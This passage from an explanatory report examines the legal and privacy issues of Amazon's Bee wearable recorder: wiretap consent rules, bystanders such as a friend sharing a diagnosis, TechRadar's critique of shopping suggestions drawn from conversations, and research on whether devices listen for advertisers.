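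Otter argued that it was working for the person who had invited it. Courts disagree on how to judge this defence. Some treat software as an extension of its user, much like a tape recorder. Others treat the company as a third party listening in if it is capable of using the conversation for its own purposes. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that Lee rejected Otter's defence at this stage because the plaintiffs alleged that Otter kept conversations and used them to develop its AI models.

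This distinction could matter a great deal for Bee. If Maya turns on no connections and the encryption works as Bee describes, Amazon cannot read the transcripts, which makes Bee look more like a tape recorder. If she turns on the shopping connection, Amazon receives information derived from the conversation and uses it to sell products. A bystander could then argue that Amazon is listening for its own commercial purposes, as the plaintiffs say Otter did. No court appears to have ruled on this argument against Bee. Even if Amazon won, Maya could still be responsible for recording without consent.

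A lawsuit filed against Granola on 30 July 2026 involves a product closer in design to Bee. Granola transcribes online meetings in real time and says it doesn't save audio. It doesn't appear as a participant, so the others in a meeting may not know that someone is using it. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) notes that Granola offers a chat message and a video watermark to alert them, but leaves both off by default. Unlike Bee, Granola uses anonymised data to improve its AI by default on some plans.

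The Granola user's consent is an obstacle to the federal claim against Granola. The plaintiffs rely on an exception to the consent rule for recordings made with a criminal or tortious purpose, but Barnes & Thornburg points out that the regional appeals court requires a purpose beyond the recording itself. A day after that analysis appeared, Lee found a similar argument for the exception plausible in the Otter case. Granola had not responded to the accusations when Barnes & Thornburg wrote.

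O'Connell, who runs a consultancy, goes further and argues that under Californian law "transcription is the interception", so a note-taker that never stores audio is still at risk. His argument rests on the wiretapping provision's ban on learning the contents of a communication, so it is stronger for a phone call that Maya transcribes with an Eclipse than for a conversation over lunch.

All three companies leave much of the work of getting consent to their customers. Otter tells account holders in its terms to make sure they have the necessary permissions, Granola says its customers are responsible for deciding what notice the law requires, and Bee prompts the user to ask for consent. These instructions are sensible, but they don't inform the other people in the conversation, and a customer who ignores them may be the easiest person to sue.

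In the Illinois claims, the plaintiffs also say Otter captured their voiceprints, measurements that identify a person by voice. Neither Amazon nor Bee appears to have explained whether Bee makes voiceprints of people who don't use it, such as Siegler's relatives, to tell them apart.

Other courts have been less receptive to wiretap claims. In January 2026, a federal judge in Illinois dismissed one against the dental company Heartland Dental and its phone provider (Holland & Knight, 2026). But Bleicher and Landis (2026) report in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* that new cases keep coming. Lawsuits now involve wearables too. In Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*, the person suing is the owner of the glasses, who says they recorded him without detecting their trigger words.

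### A friend's medical news in a Seattle café

Suppose Maya meets Tom in a Seattle café with her Frontier switched on. She hasn't mentioned it, and he tells her he has diabetes.

Washington's law applies only if the conversation is private. According to the Digital Media Law Project's *Washington Recording Law*, this depends on factors such as what the speakers intended, whether their expectation of privacy was reasonable and where they were. A café is a public place, which counts against Tom. He would still have a good argument if he lowered his voice at a corner table to share a diagnosis, but not if he told the whole room.

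The subject of the conversation may help him. In the Otter case, the only plaintiff whose invasion-of-privacy claim survived had described a call with a medical provider. The claims of those who only called their conversations "sensitive" failed. That ruling does not decide what counts as private in Washington, but it suggests that a privacy claim is easier to defend when it describes a specific medical conversation than when it is vague.

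If the conversation was private, Maya needed Tom's consent before she recorded it. She could have said, "My Bee is on and it's transcribing us. Is that all right?" Strictly, the announcement alone would have been enough, but the question would have made it easier for him to say no.

Bee would probably include the diagnosis in Maya's summary, and might store it as a fact about Tom or, by mistake, about Maya. With the shopping connection on, products for people with diabetes could conceivably appear on her Amazon homepage. No source documents such a suggestion, but Amazon has not ruled it out. If Maya's husband saw the products on the family laptop, she might have to either let him worry about her health or tell him about Tom's diagnosis.

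Tom would not be notified of any of this. He could notice the light or ask Maya, but there is no documented way for bystanders to look up what Bee has kept about them. Amazon wrote its general privacy notice, including the passage on access and deletion, for customers. Tom may be a customer, but the transcript belongs to Maya's account. If Bee's encryption works, Amazon can't read his diagnosis in her transcripts, so it also couldn't search them for his name, even if it wanted to help him.

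His best option is to ask Maya to delete the conversation, any stored facts and any exported copies, though she might not be able to remove anything that has already reached Amazon.com.

Tom could also sue her if he believed the recording had injured him. Unless he proved greater harm, he would probably recover only $100 plus his legal costs for one recorded lunch, and few people would sue a friend for that.

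The people at the next table have even less control. They wouldn't hear Maya's announcement, and her consent doesn't cover their conversation, even under federal law, because she isn't part of it. If they were talking loudly enough for her to follow, they would struggle to show that the conversation was private. They would have a better case if Bee's microphones picked up words that she couldn't hear herself, but they would probably never find out that they had been recorded.

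## TechRadar's criticism of shopping from conversations

Tom's position is part of a wider criticism by Eric Hal Schwartz, a freelance writer for TechRadar. In his 20 October 2026 opinion piece, *Amazon’s new Bee AI device*, he accepts that a device like Bee can be useful but objects to connecting it to a shop.

### Schwartz's argument

Schwartz starts with ordinary remarks about a sore back, a car making a strange noise, and a child's new interest in dinosaurs. An assistant could respond with reminders to see a doctor, take the car in and buy museum tickets. But each remark also points to a possible purchase that a retailer might otherwise not have known about.

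Amazon already knows what its customers buy, and Schwartz argues that also knowing what they say would give it a much more intimate picture of their lives. He thinks deleting the audio doesn't solve this, because the information extracted from a conversation can be just as revealing as the recording. He also thinks the shopping connection shows that Amazon imagines personal AI as devices that observe more of people's lives to anticipate what they will need.

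He concedes that the connection is opt-in, that users can delete their transcripts, and that Amazon has not said every complaint will lead to a recommendation. He also thinks people with memory difficulties, busy professionals and others with complicated schedules could benefit from reliable reminders. Part of his objection is a personal preference. He would welcome a reminder to call someone, but not a product suggestion after mentioning that he needs new shoes.

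Some of his claims describe Bee as it is now, while others predict how Amazon will use it.

| Claim | Describes or predicts? | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations can lead to product suggestions | Describes | Amazon documents this for subscribers who opt in |
| A complaint such as a sore back can lead to one | Predicts | Bee's broad description allows it, but nobody has documented a case |
| Amazon will get a more intimate picture of its customers | Predicts | Depends on how much Bee passes on |
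| Revealing information remains after Bee deletes the audio | Describes | Bee keeps summaries and facts about the user |
| Friends and colleagues have not necessarily agreed | Describes | Bee relies on the user to ask them |
| Wearing a recording device could become ordinary | Predicts | Sales figures for Bee are not public |

### "Every conversation"

TechRadar wrote in its headline that Bee "can turn every conversation into a shopping opportunity", but this applies only to Bee Pro subscribers who have opted in, and only when the microphones are on.

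The headline is more accurate for Maya, who has subscribed and connected Bee to Amazon.com, because software has to analyse all her recorded conversations to find the ones that mention a product.

"Every conversation" is a fair description of the conversations Bee might search for products when a subscriber leaves it on all day, but it exaggerates how many are likely to lead to suggestions on Amazon's homepage. If Maya and Tom spend an hour discussing a colleague's resignation, for example, Amazon may have nothing to sell them.

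### Whether a retailer would have found out anyway

Schwartz's claim about unheard needs is true mainly of things people mention and then do nothing about. If Maya's back still hurts tomorrow, she may search Amazon for a heating pad, and Amazon will learn about the problem without Bee. If she wakes up feeling fine, Amazon could have learned about it only through Bee.

Some of these remarks are worth following up, such as one about a present Maya meant to buy and forgot. Others are about needs that passed or that she decided not to spend money on. Amazon would struggle to tell these apart, since they all look like remarks with no purchase afterwards.

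Retailers and advertisers also have other ways to guess people's interests. According to *70% of Americans think their phone is listening to their conversations* (2026), an article on the website of the radio station 101.5 The Vibe, ad platforms use repeated searches, time spent on a page, location patterns and browsing on other devices in the same home. The article comes from Vibe, a similarly named advertising platform, which has an interest in convincing people that ads don't depend on microphones. If its account is right, a retailer might learn of a child's interest in dinosaurs from a sibling's tablet before anyone mentions it near a Bee.

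### The old joke about phones that listen

People often joke that Amazon recommends whatever they mention. Schwartz writes that Bee turns the joke into an explicit feature. This is one of his strongest points, because many people already believe their devices listen in order to sell them things, and researchers have found little evidence that they do.

In the survey Vibe commissioned, 70% of 1,000 American adults believed their phone listens to their conversations to influence ads, including 31% who said it definitely does. In May 2019, Consumer Reports found that 43% of American smartphone owners thought their phone was recording conversations without permission. The two surveys used different questions, so the difference between their results is not a reliable measure of how much the belief has spread.

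Moneylife's *Are Smartphones Listening?* (2026) covers a LocalCircles survey that drew responses from more than 63,000 people in India. Of those asked, 67% had seen at least one ad in the previous year that seemed connected to something they had discussed on a call. The survey recorded what people noticed, so it can't establish how advertisers chose the ads.

Segijn, Strycharz and colleagues (2025), in *My phone must be listening!*, surveyed 886 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Poland about such ads. Americans were the most likely to blame a listening device. People were also more likely to blame one if they often saw such ads or if the ad seemed to follow soon after the conversation. The survey also offered other explanations: coincidence, the traces people leave online, and priming, in which talking about a product makes someone more likely to notice an ad for it.

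A large test of Android apps found no secret listening. In *Panoptispy*, Pan, Ren and colleagues (2018) analysed the code of 17,260 apps. They then used a program that automatically tapped through about 9,100 apps that might leak recordings, and searched the data leaving the phone for sound, pictures and video. Gizmodo reported that they found no app unexpectedly switching on the microphone or sending out audio. They did find apps recording the phone's screen.

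The test had important gaps. Pan and colleagues did not examine what apps do in the background. They also looked for media files, so they would probably have missed an app that turned speech into text on the phone and sent only the text. The result is now eight years old. Even so, EFF's *Is my phone listening to me?* agrees that there is no evidence of phones listening for advertisers. EFF blames data brokers and tracking across the web instead. As a digital rights group that criticizes the advertising industry, it has no obvious reason to play down the problem.

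Cox Media Group advertised a service called "Active Listening", which it claimed could target ads by detecting relevant conversations through smart devices. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data, and customers were paying for marked-up email lists from data brokers. The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026) reports that the FTC made its settlement with Cox final in August 2026 and that Cox will pay $880,000.

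Cox had also claimed that people opted in by accepting an app's terms of service. The FTC rejected this, saying that clicking through mandatory terms is not opt-in consent to using voice data from inside people's homes. Bee's shopping connection looks much better by this standard because a user can refuse it and still use the rest of the product, though only Maya has opted in, not Tom.

Amazon is openly offering what people have long suspected companies of doing in secret. This openness is an improvement, but it could make coincidences harder to interpret. If a Bee user mentions headphones and then sees an ad for them, they may assume Bee is responsible even if the ad came from an old search. A label showing which remark led to a suggestion would help, but Amazon does not appear to have described one.

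People who think devices are listening may also speak less freely around them, a risk that Segijn and colleagues raise but did not measure in their survey. Schwartz makes a similar point about a friend who wants to discuss a diagnosis or a dispute at work. Tom might keep such things to himself around Maya's Bee, even if she has never turned on the shopping connection.

### What Amazon has done with requests to Alexa

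The evidence is much better for speech that people direct at Alexa. In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues (2022) set up nine Echo speakers, each with its own Amazon account and an interest such as fashion, dating or pets. They installed 50 voice apps on each speaker and played it sample commands. Then they visited websites while logged in to each account and recorded the ads and how much advertisers bid to show them. A tenth account, with no voice apps, served as a comparison.

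Talking to the apps raised the bids, but just installing them made no clear difference. After the conversations, six of the nine accounts attracted significantly higher bids than the comparison account. Across all nine, the median bid was roughly two to five times as high.

The study's most striking figure, bids up to 30 times higher, is less informative because it describes the highest bids for the health and fitness account, whose bids were not significantly higher overall.

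The evidence from the ads was weaker. Iqbal and colleagues checked 255 ads from Amazon by hand, and only about ten seemed to match an account's interest. The health account, for example, got ads for a dehumidifier and essential oils. But the records the researchers requested from Amazon listed advertising interests for three of the nine accounts. After the findings became public, Amazon updated its Alexa pages to disclose that it uses interactions with Alexa to target ads.

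Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Echoes of Privacy*, looked more closely at which requests matter. They created Amazon accounts for seven interests, including toys, beauty and pet supplies, and played 30 recorded requests to Alexa on each account. On some accounts the requests were only for facts, while on others they were commands, such as adding an item to a shopping list. They then asked Amazon for the data it held.

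Every account used to give commands received the expected interest label, after about eight days on average, but no account used to ask general questions did. Typing the commands on Amazon's website had the same effect as speaking them, so Amazon seemed to respond to the shopping rather than the voice. The researchers found no sign that Apple built profiles from requests to Siri.

These studies partly support Schwartz's claim about a more intimate picture. Amazon has used spoken requests to infer advertising interests, and did so before explaining the practice clearly. However, the 2024 results suggest that it once used a fairly narrow range of requests and ignored questions with no direct connection to shopping. A remark to a friend about a sore back would have been well outside that range.

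Alexa for Shopping can now suggest flour to someone who was only chatting about a sourdough starter, and Bee extends suggestions to conversations with other people. These changes make Schwartz's prediction more plausible than it would have been two years ago. But both studies tested the older Alexa, and they measured advertising, not Bee's recommendations. Researchers could repeat the 2024 experiment with Bee by comparing accounts whose users mention products, only problems, or neither.

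### What deleting the audio achieves

Schwartz is right that a transcript can be as revealing as a recording. If Tom tells Maya that he has diabetes, the transcript reveals the diagnosis as clearly as the audio would. Text is also easier to search, so someone could find the diagnosis in seconds among months of lunch conversations.

But deleting the audio achieves more than he acknowledges. Iqbal and colleagues note that voice recordings can reveal a speaker's age, health, mood and confidence, even if the speaker never mentions them. Once the audio is gone, nobody can analyse Tom's voice for signs of illness or stress.

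Schwartz mentions encryption only briefly, but it affects how far his objection applies. If encryption works as Bee describes, Amazon cannot read Maya's transcripts while her connections are off. His objection is therefore strongest for data that leaves Bee through the shopping connection, and much weaker for an owner who uses Bee only for summaries.

### Whether shopping is what Bee is for

Bee sold a listening device before Amazon bought the company. In early 2026, Amazon presented the device as a way to understand oneself, with customers comparing one feature to a coach who knows their life. The shopping connection came later, so the history doesn't support reading Schwartz's last point as a claim that Amazon built Bee to sell things.

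Schwartz writes that shopping is one of the product's aims and that this reveals something about Amazon's vision for AI. The first claim is plainly true, because Amazon advertises the connection to shopping. The second is an interpretation. Still, when Amazon bought Bee in 2025, he wrote in TechRadar's *If you felt like Amazon could eavesdrop on you before* that suggesting products people had just talked about might become part of Amazon's business model, and Amazon launched the feature about fifteen months later.

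This was an easy prediction to make about a retailer buying a company that makes recording devices, and getting it right doesn't show that his other predictions will come true. His larger worry, that recording devices will become ordinary accessories, depends on whether people want them. Reviews as enthusiastic as Siegler's suggest that some people do, and Siegler praised Bee's memory, not its shopping suggestions.

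### Replies in defence of the feature

The simplest reply is that Maya chose this. She bought the device, pays for the plan and turned on the connection. Most people do far less before a website tracks them. If she finds the suggestions useful, Schwartz's dislike of them is no reason to take them away.

This is a good answer to the charge that Amazon is eavesdropping on its own customers. It is less convincing on how much Maya understood when she agreed, because Amazon hasn't documented whether the connection sends the company a single word or a whole summary. It also doesn't address the concern about bystanders such as Tom.

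Another reply is that a useful reminder and a sales prompt can be the same message. If Maya has run out of dish soap, a picture of her usual brand with a button to buy it is both. Schwartz's distinction between remembering a promise and suggesting shoes may then depend on whether the person wanted the shoes. For someone with a poor memory, one tap could be much easier than keeping a list and going to a shop.

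But Maya doesn't need the shopping connection for the reminder. Bee Pro can already suggest "buy dish soap" as a task, which leaves her free to buy it at the supermarket, borrow some or check the cupboard first. The connection adds a product and makes Amazon the seller. If she had also told Tom that she was trying to spend less this month, a friend who remembered both remarks might not bring up the new headphones she had mentioned. Nothing Amazon has published indicates that Bee would hold back in the same way. People with memory difficulties could benefit most from the prompts, but they may also find it hardest to tell whether they had decided to buy something.

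Defenders can also point out that Amazon already infers what people need from their searches, without recording their conversations. Customers can now type whole questions into the search bar, and Amazon gives the examples of asking for a good skincare routine for men or help planning a unicorn-themed birthday party. Such questions can reveal as much about someone's life as a remark over lunch.

A person who types a question into Amazon's search bar has decided to tell Amazon. Maya can think about her skin for weeks and mention it to Tom without ever searching for anything, and until now no shop would have found out. If Amazon can already work out most of what Maya needs, the case for paying for Bee's suggestions is also weaker, because they will often be for things she would have seen anyway. The rest will come disproportionately from matters she had chosen not to look up.
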